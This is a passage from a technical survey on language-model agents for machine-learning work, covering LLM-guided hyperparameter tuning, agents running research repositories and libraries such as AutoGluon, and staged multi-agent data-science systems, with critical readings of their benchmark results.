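GPT-4 Turbo's large lead at ten trials is gone by 60. By average rank, however, it is still first at 60 trials, and the Gaussian process overtakes it by 100. Each method ran only once per task, so small differences mean little. The prompts for the first two rows asked for a setting without any analysis. Asking for a short analysis first reduced GPT-4 Turbo's gains to 13.7% and 12.1%, although it helped GPT-3.5.

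If the language model is strong early and the classical optimiser late, it makes sense to use them in that order. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo choose the first ten of 30 trials and the optimiser with the random-forest surrogate choose the rest. This combination matched or improved on the optimiser alone in 21 of the 32 tasks.

### LLAMBO, a language model inside the optimiser

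*Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024) keeps the structure of Bayesian optimisation but replaces its parts. Its system, LLAMBO, uses GPT-3.5 for three tasks.

A language model can propose the initial hyperparameter settings for a search, in place of random ones. The prompt describes the model being tuned and the dataset, and requests several varied settings.

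The second is proposing candidates. LLAMBO sets a target score, shows the language model all past settings with their scores, and requests a setting that would reach the target. The target is

$$s' = s_{min} - \alpha\,(s_{max} - s_{min}),$$

where $s_{min}$ and $s_{max}$ are the best and worst losses so far. In the main tests $\alpha$ was −0.1, so with losses between 32 and 42 the target would be 33, slightly worse than the best. That sounds unambitious, but when the target lay well beyond anything in the history, the average quality of the proposals fell. LLAMBO collects 20 candidates in this way.

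Third, the language model serves as the surrogate. It predicts each candidate's score ten times, with the past trials in a different order each time because the order affects its answer. The mean and spread of the ten predictions go into the expected-improvement rule, which picks one of the 20 candidates. Choosing one trial therefore takes about 200 predictions, far more computation than a classical surrogate needs, so the method makes sense only if training also takes a lot of computation.

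The main test used 25 public tasks from the Bayesmark benchmark and 25 more built on private or artificial data that GPT-3.5 could not have seen. In each run, every method started from the same five random points, rather than from LLAMBO's opening guesses, and then ran 25 trials. LLAMBO had the lowest average regret (the gap to the best known score, on a scale from 0 to 1) on both sets, and its lead was largest in the early trials.

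LLAMBO's results vary widely by type of model. On the public tasks, its average final rank among ten methods was 2.0 for decision trees, ahead of the runner-up's 3.7, but 5.1 for neural networks, behind several classical methods. On the private and artificial data, it averaged 2.1 for random forests but 4.9 for support vector machines, where one Gaussian-process optimiser averaged 2.3.

Liu and colleagues leave the cause open, but the hyperparameter ranges may explain part of it. Bayesmark lets the minimum size of a tree's final groups vary from 1% to 49% of the rows. At 49%, a tree can split the data only once. Anybody who knows what the hyperparameter means will stay near the bottom of the range, while a classical optimiser has to locate the good values by trial. Consistent with this, LLAMBO's predictions and proposals got worse when Liu and colleagues removed the task description and replaced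 the hyperparameters' names with symbols such as $X_1$.

Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov (2025) replicated some of these findings in *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization*, using Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, instead of GPT-3.5. The opening guesses again beat random ones, and the proposed candidates were better than TPE's. In the original paper, the language model surrogate predicted scores more accurately than a Gaussian process or SMAC, but in the replication SMAC was the most accurate and the language model was overconfident. Two smaller models gave unstable or invalid predictions.

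### AgentHPO, which runs the training itself

In both of these methods, the language model receives a setting and a number. *Large Language Model Agent for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Liu, Gao and Li, 2024) introduces AgentHPO, which also uses the training logs. AgentHPO has two agents. The Creator reads a description of the task, proposes a setting and gives reasons for it. The Executor writes the setting into a configuration file, runs the training script, reads the log and summarises what happened. The Creator then revises the setting using all the summaries so far.

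A log contains information that a final score doesn't. In GPT-3.5's first trial on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, training accuracy rose above 99% while validation accuracy stayed around 80%, a clear case of overfitting. Its best trial, the seventh, used a tenth of the first trial's learning rate.

The tests covered 12 tasks, including image classification, translation and recommendation, with ten trials each. The table shows results for four of the tasks, with scores multiplied by 100.

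| Task | First trial, random | First trial, GPT-4 | Best of 10, random | Best of 10, GPT-4 | Best of 100, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 48.4 | 82.6 | 77.4 | 85.2 | 85.1 |
| Butterfly photographs (accuracy) | 20.3 | 78.2 | 63.6 | 85.9 | 78.3 |
| House prices (R²) | 50.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 58.0 | 56.9 |
| Links between papers (ROC AUC) | 90.5 | 90.8 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 95.1 |

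Across all 12 tasks, GPT-4's first setting scored 61% higher on average than a random one. After ten trials, its lead over random search was 6.7% and GPT-3.5's was 3.8%, though GPT-3.5 did worse than random search on translation. A task cost about $3 with GPT-4 and 12 cents with GPT-3.5.

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 also beat the best human results by 1.5%, but no person tuned anything in this experiment. The "human" result is the best of the 100 random trials, because they argue that so many draws almost certainly include one from the top 5% of the search space. But the top 5% of a very wide space need not be good. The learning rate for images could be anything from 0.00001 to 0.1, and on the butterfly images GPT-3.5's first setting already averaged 81.5%, above the best of all 100 random trials. Liu and colleagues also didn't test a Bayesian optimiser, which they list as future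 work. AgentHPO's results therefore show that GPT-4 avoids bad settings that random search tries, but not that it tunes better than a person or a classical optimiser.

### Does prior knowledge save trials?

All three methods do best at the start, as one would expect if their advantage comes from prior knowledge. This advantage doesn't seem to depend on having seen the particular dataset, since LLAMBO did well on private data and the butterfly photographs were newer than the training data of both GPT models.

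Well-known test problems can make a language model look better at optimization than it is. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten tries to find the minimum of several textbook functions of two variables. On one of these, the Ackley function, it found the exact minimum in every run. When they shifted the function by less than one unit in each direction, GPT-4's best value averaged 2.2 to 3.0, depending on the prompt, compared with about 5.3 for random search on either version. On another shifted function, Himmelblau's, GPT-4 did worse than random search in three of four set-ups. The original Ackley function has its minimum at (0, 0), so GPT-4 may have memorized it or may have tried a round number in the middle of the range.

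A more serious problem is that libraries' default settings already contain much of the useful prior knowledge, because developers chose values that usually work. Zhang and colleagues even listed each hyperparameter's default value in their prompts for HPOBench. A language model that starts near the defaults will easily beat an optimiser that starts at random, even if it knows nothing else.

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) tested this explanation on tabular data, with equal budgets and repeated runs. The language model's early advantage came from starting the search at the default configuration. Its own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points to the cross-validation score and produced no measurable improvement on held-out data. A classical search that also started from the default caught up within a few trials and then pulled ahead. This leaves little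 reason to use a language model to choose hyperparameters for tabular data. The case is stronger for new architectures or unusual hardware, where there may be no good default to start from.

### Fixed ranges and editable code

The comparison moved to a harder task in 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published autoresearch. In this small program, an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a language model with about 50 million weights, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the validation score improves. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The agent lowered it from about 0.991 to about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials.

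Some readers objected that this was hyperparameter tuning under a new name. Karpathy replied on the forum Hacker News that the agent can change the code in any way and learns as it goes. He admitted, though, that without more specific instructions it seems to fall back on something like tuning. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling older automated searches for network designs "totally useless by comparison".

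Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran that comparison in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. A script extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's code, including the network's depth and several learning rates, and the researchers set a range for each. Every method started from Karpathy's defaults and ran three times, with 24 hours of training time per run. Some methods could only choose values for the 14 hyperparameters, while others could rewrite the code.

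Most of the language-model methods used Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. The researchers also tried code editing with Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time. CMA-ES, one of the classical methods, samples settings from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings that gave better results. The last column gives the share of trials that crashed because the GPU ran out of memory.

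| Method | What it could change | Best score (mean of 3 runs) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent, Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| SMAC | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9778 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent, Qwen 27B | Any code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, Qwen 27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9862 | 48% |
| Random search | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9873 | 56% |
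| Agent, Qwen 27B | 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 1% |

The classical methods won easily within the fixed ranges. The Qwen agent rarely crashed, but only because it made tiny changes to the defaults, and it finished behind random search. LLAMBO's prompts included every earlier crash, yet it still proposed settings that ran out of memory almost as often as random ones did. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that small and mid-sized models have trouble keeping track of a long history of trials. They did not run these fixed-range agents with Opus 4.6, so this comparison provides little evidence about the strongest models.

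A better model helps when the task is editing code. Going from Qwen to Opus 4.6 improved the score from 0.9814 to 0.9770. Ferreira and colleagues write that this still falls short of TPE, but the difference is 0.0002 and the standard deviations between runs are about ten times that, so the two are effectively tied. The classical methods also relied on earlier human work. Karpathy had already written the program with its important constants at the top, and people had chosen sensible ranges for them, which the agent did not need.

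An agent that edits code can also find improvements outside any list of hyperparameters. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents worked on the same kind of task and reached about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while a single autoresearch agent took 65. In another test, the single agent made 100 attempts without an accepted improvement. The team's first success in that test came from changing the order of two operations inside the network, which the single agent had never proposed. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes an agent that enlarged the network, invented a sparse form of memory for it, and then retuned batch sizes and the training schedule for the new design. TPE could have enlarged the network and done the tuning, but it could not have invented the sparse memory.

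However, letting a language model write its own code does not always improve results. On a dataset of New York taxi trips, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo five trials either to write and tune its own model or to choose settings from a fixed range. Both approaches did far better than random search, but choosing from the fixed range gave less than half the test loss of writing code. The task was simple, and a good range was already available.

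All the autoresearch figures are validation scores on text used repeatedly during the search, so part of each gain may be overfitting. This affects both classical methods and agents, and it matters more for the absolute gains than for the ranking.

### Combining the two

The best result in Ferreira and colleagues' study came from Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model. CMA-ES runs the search, but on 30% of the trials the language model receives CMA-ES's proposal, a description of its current search distribution, the five best settings and the last 20 trials, and may replace the proposal. Qwen 27B nearly always replaced it. In one trial, Qwen changed the proposed batch sizes from 61 and 133,143 to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. It also switched the network to a pattern of attention, the mechanism by which each word draws on earlier ones, that needs less computation.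 That trial set a new best score for its run.

Centaur reached 0.9763 with Qwen 27B and 0.9739 with Opus 4.6, against 0.9785 for CMA-ES alone. With a 0.8-billion-weight model choosing only 10% of the trials, it reached 0.9744. Such a small model probably knows little about training networks, so some of the benefit may come from occasionally jumping away from where CMA-ES is searching. Too many jumps do harm, though. When Qwen 27B chose 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, hardly better than the starting point. These variations had only two runs each.

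In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) instead give the language model control of the search. Their agent, Sara, has a complete Bayesian optimiser as a tool. It can accept, adjust or ignore the optimiser's proposals, and it can narrow the ranges or switch the acquisition rule partway through a run. With no useful prior knowledge, Sara matched standard Bayesian optimisation. When the prompt included relevant knowledge in plain language, it outperformed LLAMBO, Centaur and Ax, an established optimiser. Unlike a conventional optimiser, which fixes the goal at the start, Sara can change it during a run, for instance if a user decides that memory use matters as well as accuracy.

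It is not yet clear how much a stronger language model adds to such systems. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) compared 12 models as tuners. Their scores all fell between 76 and 80 on pretraining a small language model, but ranged from 0 to 139 on tuning a room-selection program. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) tested seven frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, on five optimisation tasks. Models that did very well on one task often did badly on another, and price predicted performance poorly. The language model also did not need to stay active for the whole run, which agrees with an early experiment by Zhang and colleagues that switched to a classical optimiser after ten trials.

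## Using machine-learning libraries and other people's code

In the tuning experiments, the agents started from a training script that already worked. Getting such a script to work requires a different skill, making existing software run correctly on a new task. This differs from designing a new model because the model already exists, and success depends on details such as version numbers and file names.

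Suppose a research group has published a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and a hotel chain wants to train it on its guests' reviews. Someone has to find the group's repository (its published folder of code and documentation) and read the README, which explains how to use the program. They then install the dependencies, the other packages the program needs, often in versions several years old. Next they write a command with the right arguments, which are settings such as the learning rate or the location of the reviews. They run it, read the error message, correct something and run it again. Some mistakes produce no error message. For example, if the argument for the data is wrong, the program may train on the film reviews that came with it.

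### Commands from a README file

*ML-BENCH* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests how well language models use code from 18 popular repositories, including those of several image generators. Eight graduate students read the README files, picked out about nine practical tasks per repository and noted the important arguments of each. They combined different values of these arguments, used ChatGPT to turn each combination into an instruction, and produced the correct code from templates. This gave 9,641 examples, 260 of them in the test set. A typical instruction is to use a particular set of saved weights to generate a picture of a girl riding a horse. The answer is a single command, but its values often differ from those in the README's example.

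In the single-answer setting, the software is already installed and the language model writes the code without running it. Performance is measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. When the prompt contained the README passage with the necessary information, GPT-4o solved 36% of the tasks on the first attempt and 50% within five. On the first attempt, it solved 33% when given the whole repository, truncated if too long, and 26% when given passages found by keyword search. The graduate students solved 59 of 68 tasks, or 87%.

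Finding the right page of documentation was only a small part of the difficulty. Many errors were small mistakes in applying it. Models wrote `--lr` where the program required `--learning-rate`, or "citeseer" where it accepted only "Citeseer". In one case a model set BERT, an early language model, to preserve capital letters but loaded the version that ignores them. Others failed to join a folder name and a file name into a valid path.

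The agent setting starts from a nearly empty machine, so the agent must also install packages and download data. Despite this extra work, GPT-4o solved 76% of a 68-task sample with OpenDevin, an open-source scaffold, at 25 cents per solved task. An agent that writes an option the program doesn't accept, such as `--lr`, sees the error and can try again. The two settings use slightly different measures of success, however, so the ability to see errors may not explain the whole improvement. Results also varied widely by scaffold. With the same version of GPT-4, the success rate was 9% with AutoGen, 43% with SWE-agent and 59% with OpenDevin.

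### Little-known repositories

Popular repositories have good documentation and many users who report bugs. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington wanted a test closer to ordinary research code. Their benchmark, *SUPER* (2024), has 45 full tasks, each from a different repository. The repositories have a median of 14 GitHub stars, compared with 9,632 for those in ML-Bench.

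A typical task is to train a model with the repository's code, often on a dataset that its documentation never mentions, and report the resulting score. Hired experts first solved every task, using an average of 44 lines of code, and an agent gets credit only for values within 0.01 of theirs. Each task needs at most ten minutes of computing and no graphics processor (GPU). These limits save money but add work, because the agent may have to find where the code loads its data and restrict it to the first ten examples.

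The best agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4o, scored 16.3% on the full tasks. To find out where agents got stuck, the researchers also made 152 sub-problems by removing one part of an expert's solution and running other parts in advance. On these, the same agent scored 46.1%. The table gives its accuracy on the main types of sub-problem.

| Type of sub-problem | Example | Average lines in the expert's solution | Accuracy |
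|---|---|---|---|
| Running without a GPU | Remove commands that move data to the GPU | 5.1 | 73% |
| Other errors | Fix arrays of incompatible shapes | 5.8 | 61% |
| Dependencies | Install an older version of a library | 4.1 | 54% |
| Reaching the final goal | Run the evaluation and report its result | 6.5 | 43% |
| Configuration | Set hyperparameters in the scripts | 8.2 | 38% |
| Data | Make the code load a new dataset | 22.7 | 27% |

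The agent did best when it had a specific error message to work from. Loading a new dataset takes more code and requires understanding how the repository's files fit together, but agents often skipped reading them. They invented arguments such as `n_examples=10`, or missed an existing argument and tried to edit the files instead. Once they chose an approach, they stuck with it until it failed. Letting a similar agent reflect on a failed attempt and start again raised its score on the sub-problems slightly, from 41.6% to 45.4%.

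If a task required a dependency fix, a configuration change and a new dataset, the agent would complete all three only about 6% of the time, assuming its chances of success on each were independent.

The gap between agents' scores of 76% on ML-Bench and 16% on *SUPER* has at least two likely causes. ML-Bench's tasks come from README files, which usually contain a command similar to the one needed, whereas many of *SUPER*'s tasks go beyond the documentation. ML-Bench also required agents to produce code that ran as instructed, while *SUPER* required them to report the right numbers.

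### How MLZero chooses and uses a library

An agent that always uses the same few well-maintained libraries avoids most of these difficulties. MLZero, the research system behind Amazon's AutoGluon Assistant, works this way. The user supplies a folder of raw files and, optionally, a short description of the task, and the system returns predictions and the code that made them (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025). It divides the work among nine specialised agents, but the order of the steps is easy to follow.

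The system first has to work out what the files are. One of its test datasets contains 400,000 scanned documents in nested folders, too many to list in a prompt. Ordinary code groups the files by folder and extension. If there are more than five folder names at any level, it replaces them with a wildcard. For each group, the language model writes a short program that opens an example file and prints details such as a table's column names and first rows. It also looks for a README or similar file and summarises the goal.

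The language model then picks a library from a short list of descriptions. The list has three AutoGluon libraries (for tables, for images and text, and for forecasting) and another library for document search. If none fits, the model can write ordinary machine-learning code.

For documentation, MLZero uses tutorials that a language model has condensed in advance, each with a summary of under 100 words. On every attempt, the language model selects up to five that suit the task and the latest error. Up-to-date documentation matters because libraries change. For example, AutoGluon 1.4.0 raises an error for one way of specifying several forecasting models that worked in version 1.3.1. A language model that learned the old form will keep writing it unless the prompt corrects it.

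When a program fails, the language model writes a short summary of the cause and a suggested fix, and the scaffold includes both in the prompt for the next attempt. On eight datasets, this produced valid results every time. The success rate was 75% without the suggested fixes and 83% with shortened error messages instead of summaries. A diagnosis without advice may therefore be worse than a shortened error message.

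MLZero stops at the first program that runs and produces a sensible log, or after five attempts. Unlike AIDE, it does not then look for a better score. The search for a good model happens inside AutoGluon.

### MLZero's 92% and its baselines

Fang and colleagues built their own benchmark of 25 datasets, covering tables, images, text, scanned documents and forecasting. They ran each system three times on every dataset. A run succeeded if it produced valid predictions in the required format within three hours. Codex CLI, in the table below, is OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, while AutoKaggle and DS-Agent are data-science agents from 2024.

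| System | Language model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| MLZero | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.0% |
| MLZero without its libraries | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.3% |
| Codex CLI | o4-mini | 69.3% |
| MLZero | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.3% |
| AIDE with MLZero's tutorials | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.3% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.3% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-4.1 | 14.7% |
| AutoKaggle | GPT-4o | 14.7% |
| DS-Agent | GPT-4o | 13.3% |

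The paper's abstract reports a success rate 263.6% higher than that of competing methods, but that figure compares MLZero with AIDE in its default form. MLZero's success rate is 33%, or 23 percentage points, higher than that of the strongest competitor, Codex CLI using o4-mini.

Fang and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair. They gave AIDE the same language model, time limit and number of attempts (five) as MLZero, and collected its output by hand when it saved files in the wrong place. The version of AIDE with tutorials also received MLZero's instructions for writing code. Codex CLI had no limit on the number of steps.

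Other choices favoured MLZero. Allowing five attempts suits a system that stops at its first success better than one that searches through many versions of a program to improve it. Many of the datasets came from earlier papers on AutoGluon, so the researchers had good reason to expect that its libraries could handle them. The libraries' notes also explain how to save the output of image-segmentation tasks, which three of the 25 datasets involve.

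A success rate also doesn't measure the quality of the predictions. AIDE produced at least one valid result on 12 datasets, and its average score was better than MLZero's on six of them. On photographs of skin lesions, for instance, AIDE scored 0.81 and MLZero 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These averages leave out failed runs, which favors AIDE, but they suggest that MLZero's main advantage is that it produces valid results more often.

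The gap in success rate was much smaller on MLE-bench Lite, a set of past Kaggle competitions assembled by OpenAI's researchers. MLZero produced valid solutions for 18 of 21 competitions and AIDE for 17. MLZero's solutions ranked higher on average, but Fang and colleagues took AIDE's results from an earlier publication instead of rerunning it, so the language models and hardware may have differed. These results are therefore only weak evidence that MLZero has a large advantage in success rate or solution quality.

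### Tenth place in the AutoML Grand Prix

According to Amazon Science's *AutoGluon assistant*, an earlier version of the assistant competed against people in the 2024 Kaggle AutoML Grand Prix, which had $75,000 in prizes. The fully automated entry came tenth and was the only automated agent to score points. AutoGluon's list of competition results gives the number of entrants as 1,116, which puts tenth place within the top 1%.

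The Amazon article presents this result alongside the design of MLZero, but the entrant was the assistant's 2024 version, which handled only tables. MLZero became version 1.0 of the assistant in 2025. AutoGluon's *ML Assistant for Competitive Machine Learning* describes the 2024 version as a combination of a language model and AutoGluon that let users state a problem in plain words instead of writing code.

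Much of the credit probably belongs to the library. According to the release notes for AutoGluon's *Version 1.2.0*, the top three teams also used AutoGluon, and two of its developers led the second-place team. The list of results shows that nine of the top ten teams used it. Erickson and colleagues had already shown in 2020 that AutoGluon could do very well on Kaggle without a language model. None of these accounts reports how AutoGluon would have placed in the Grand Prix with default settings and no assistant, so the result doesn't show how much the language model added to the predictions. It does show that a system could go from a written description to a competitive entry without a person writing code.

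### Calling a library or writing new code

An experiment that removed such libraries from MLZero gives the most direct evidence on whether agents should use them. The system's success rate fell from 92.0% to 69.3%, although the experiment also removed the libraries' tutorials. The quality of the predictions often fell too. In a search for answers to financial questions, the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top ten results dropped from 0.50 to 0.22, and the score for predicting forest types dropped from 0.98 to 0.88. On a few datasets, however, the agent's own code did slightly better, scoring 0.89 on classifying scanned documents, compared with 0.87 for the library, and 0.88 on German news articles, compared with 0.86.

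Other people have also spent years testing a mature library. AutoGluon handles mixed column types, validation and model stacking, which an agent would otherwise have to write and debug. Agents benefit from later improvements to the library too. According to AutoGluon, the strongest preset in version 1.4.0 does better in five minutes than the previous best did in four hours. That preset needs a GPU and uses its new set of models only on tables of up to 30,000 rows.

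The main weakness of a library is its limited coverage. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot handle many of the tasks in MLE-bench Lite, including some that involve audio or turning one image into another. A library also isn't designed around the peculiarities of any one dataset. AutoGluon's developers stress that people who won competitions with it in 2024 often added features and tuned hyperparameters by hand. For a standard table, it makes sense for an agent to call the library first, then work on cleaning the data and writing features. The library's score also serves as a baseline for any custom model. For a new architecture or an unusual kind of data, the agent has to write more of the code itself or adapt a research repository.

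Better language models have made mechanical tasks, such as installing packages, looking up arguments and fixing version conflicts, much easier. In Fang and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-4.1 with o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same month, raised Codex CLI's success rate from 14.7% to 69.3%. By 2026, the strongest coding agents did these tasks routinely. In Ferreira and colleagues' tuning study, few of the programs that Claude Opus 4.6 edited ran out of memory.

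Running without errors is a poor test of whether an agent has done the right thing. *SUPER* compared an automatic check that the script had run with a check of the final answer, and the two agreed in only 69% of cases. Some scripts ran with the wrong settings, and others produced the right answer before crashing on something unimportant, such as drawing a figure.

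## Planning in stages and dividing the work among agents

MLZero relies on a library and stops at the first program that works. Other systems from 2024 tried to automate a data scientist's whole routine of exploring and cleaning data, making features, training models and checking results. AIDE writes a complete program in one step and then improves it. DS-Agent, Data Interpreter, AutoML-Agent and AutoKaggle break the job into stages and work through them with a plan, a team of agents or both.

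For the house-price table, a plan might be to fill in the missing floor areas, add a column for age at sale, train three types of model and keep the one with the lowest validation error. The language model can then write code for one step at a time. The agents in a team are usually language models, often the same one, given different instructions. The survey *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangements. Some systems pair a planner with an executor or a coder with a reviewer. Others are organized like a software company, with a manager agent that assigns the work.

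### Adapting winning solutions from Kaggle

Language models in early 2024 often wrote poor plans for machine-learning projects, while Kaggle had many good ones. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) therefore collected winning teams' reports and high-scoring code from recent competitions, and used GPT-3.5 to summarise the code in words. Their system, *DS-Agent*, uses case-based reasoning, an old AI method that finds a similar past problem, adapts its solution, tests the result and revises it.

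DS-Agent first retrieves the stored cases whose text is most similar to the task description. The language model ranks them by how useful they look given the last experiment, and writes a plan based on the top-ranked case. It writes the program, fixes any errors and summarises the outcome for the next round. If a solution overfits in one round, a different case can rank first in the next.

On 12 tasks involving text, tables and time series, DS-Agent with GPT-4 produced a working model in every run, at a cost of $1.60 per run. Its average rank was 5.0, compared with 9.8 for ResearchAgent, an earlier agent for machine-learning research (lower is better). These results may slightly overstate DS-Agent's performance, because it scores its model on the test set after each round and saves the program if the score has improved. Later rounds can then retrieve the saved programs.

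The other 18 tasks provide cleaner evidence. The language model had one attempt at each, without feedback, to adapt a solution saved from the first 12 tasks. GPT-4's programs ran 99% of the time when the prompt contained the most similar saved solution, and at most 60% of the time otherwise. GPT-4's average rank was 28.2 with no example, 28.0 with a random one and 12.7 with the most similar one. Since it had one attempt in all three cases, the relevant example must account for the difference. Adding more examples made the results worse.

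### A plan that changes with the results

*Data Interpreter* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) represents a plan as a graph of tasks and their dependencies. For the house-price table, training depends on the new features, which depend on the cleaned data, while a chart of prices by neighbourhood needs only the cleaned data. The language model writes code for each task using the results of the tasks before it. If the code still fails after a set number of corrections, the language model revises the plan. The scaffold compares the new plan with the old one and keeps all finished work up to the first difference.

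On seven Kaggle datasets, Data Interpreter averaged 0.95 on a scale that combines different measures of success, ahead of OpenDevin at 0.88 and AutoGen at 0.86. It cost $0.84 on average, compared with $3.01 for OpenDevin. Two difficult datasets account for over four-fifths of its lead over OpenDevin. On the other five, the two systems were within 0.04 of each other.

Hong and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. On four of the datasets, a simple loop that wrote and ran code scored about 0.37. Adding the task graph raised the score to 0.85, and adding a component that integrates ready-made tools into the code raised it to 0.94. The simple loop also used simpler prompts, so the task graph may not account for all of the first increase.

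The benefit also depended on the language model. On 257 questions about data files, an older version of GPT-4 scored 75.2% when asked directly and 73.6% inside Data Interpreter. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to the growing record of plans and results, which exceeded the amount of text this model could process at once. Data Interpreter improved the score of GPT-4o, which accepts longer inputs, from 75.9% to 94.9%.

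### From one sentence to a deployed model

Trirat, Jeong and Hwang (2024) designed *AutoML-Agent* to cover the whole path from finding data to delivering a ready-to-use model. One of their example requests is "Build a model to detect spam messages".

An Agent Manager first checks that the request is usable, and asks the user for clarification if not. A Prompt Agent then turns the request into a structured record, which might specify text classification, two possible labels and a limit on response time. The Agent Manager looks up relevant knowledge, such as research papers, and drafts several plans. One plan might count the words in each message and train a linear classifier, while another might adapt a small pretrained language model.

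The Agent Manager splits each plan into sub-tasks. A Data Agent works out how to obtain, clean and analyse the messages, and a Model Agent looks for suitable models and hyperparameters. Both predict what their steps would produce without running any code, and the Agent Manager picks the plan with the best predicted outcome. An Operation Agent then writes the program, runs it and fixes its errors. At several points, the system checks the work against the original request and sends failures back for revision. The result is a trained model with an endpoint, an address where other software can send a message and receive "spam" or "not spam". Rahman and colleagues found that data-science agents covered deployment less than any other stage.

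Predicting results instead of training candidates saves a lot of time. Trirat and colleagues report that AutoML-Agent was eight times as fast as SELA, which trains its candidates as it searches, and that its results were similar or better. But if the Agent Manager rejects the best plan because of a wrong prediction, no later step will reveal the mistake. AutoML-GPT had the same weakness in 2023.

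The tests covered 14 datasets and seven types of task, including image classification and forecasting. When requests included specific constraints, Trirat and colleagues' team of agents had a success rate of 87.1%, compared with 50.7% for GPT-4 alone and 37.5% for DS-Agent. In their ablation, splitting plans into sub-tasks and verifying the results both improved on planning from retrieved knowledge alone. The ablation doesn't show whether the sub-tasks needed separate agents.

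### Fixed phases with tests between them

*AutoKaggle* (Li, Zang and colleagues, 2024) has six phases in a fixed order: understanding the task, a first look at the data, cleaning, a closer look, feature engineering, and modelling. Five agents (a Reader, Planner, Developer, Reviewer and Summarizer) share the work. The Developer can call expert-written functions for common jobs such as removing duplicate rows. It gets up to five attempts to fix its code, and the system can try each phase three times.

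Code that runs must also pass unit tests, which are short programs that check its output. After the cleaning phase, for example, a test can check that no missing values remain.

Li and colleagues ran AutoKaggle five times on each of eight Kaggle competitions with tabular data. With GPT-4o, 83% of runs ended in a valid submission, compared with 58% for AIDE with the same model. They combined validity and quality in one score,

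$$\text{CS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{VS} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ANPS},$$

where VS is the share of valid submissions and ANPS is the average performance of the successful runs, on a common scale. AutoKaggle scored 0.82 and AIDE 0.64. Solving the formula for ANPS shows where the gap comes from. On the seven competitions where both systems had valid submissions, the average ANPS is 0.815 for AutoKaggle and 0.809 for AIDE. AutoKaggle finished more often, but its finished models were hardly any better.

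Ablations on four of the competitions suggest why it finished more often. Without unit tests, the completion rate fell from 85% to 10%. Without the expert-written functions, it fell to 58%, although the best scores stayed about the same. When the Developer was not allowed to correct errors, only one run succeeded, but allowing more than ten corrections brought no further gain. A failed unit test also triggers a new attempt, so part of the tests' effect may come from the extra calls to the language model.

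AutoKaggle was less reliable with a stronger planner. When o1-mini, a reasoning model, replaced GPT-4o as the Planner, the share of valid submissions fell from 83% to 70%. Li and colleagues think o1-mini's plans were too complicated for AutoKaggle's fixed phases. But the runs that succeeded with o1-mini scored higher than those planned by GPT-4o.

### How early mistakes spread

Dividing a job into stages makes each stage easier, but mistakes in one stage carry over to later ones. Suppose the cleaning code for the house-price table replaces missing floor areas with zero and runs without an error. The next stage divides the number of rooms by the floor area, which gives infinite values, and training then crashes with a message about the model. An agent that sees only the training stage may use all its attempts trying to fix the wrong code. If the cleaning code fills in a plausible but wrong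 value instead, nothing crashes, but the predictions are worse.

In AutoKaggle, errors were most common in cleaning (25%) and feature engineering (22.5%). When feature engineering failed, the whole attempt failed in 31% of cases. The unit tests are meant to catch such errors before the next phase starts, which probably explains much of their large effect.

Data Interpreter can revise its plan, but it generally counts a task as successful once the code runs. The revised plan can therefore keep a cleaning step that runs but produces wrong values. DS-Agent revises its whole plan in every round, so it can drop a bad cleaning step, but only if the summary of the last run shows some sign of the problem.

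Staged systems also did worse when other researchers tested them. DS-Agent never failed on its developers' 12 tasks, but it failed more often than not in Trirat and colleagues' comparison. In Fang and colleagues' tests of MLZero, DS-Agent and AutoKaggle each succeeded in fewer than 15% of runs, although AutoKaggle's phases were designed for tabular data and many of the datasets contain images, text or documents.

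### One agent or several

None of these results shows that a team of agents does better than one. Li and colleagues tested AutoKaggle without its functions, unit tests and corrections, but not without its five roles. The measured gains of Data Interpreter and DS-Agent came from a task graph, tools and retrieved solutions, all of which a single agent could use.

A team of agents usually makes more calls to the language model than a single agent, which gives it more chances to find a good answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore argues that a fair test should give both the same information and, where possible, the same budget, so that only coordination differs.

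In 2026, *Investigating Component Contributions in Multi-Agent ML Systems* came close to such a test. It started from a single agent that could look up documentation and similar solutions and revised its program for up to ten rounds. The experimenters then changed one part at a time, keeping the language model (DeepSeek-V3.2) and the 24-hour limit the same. The table shows scores on all 75 past Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench.

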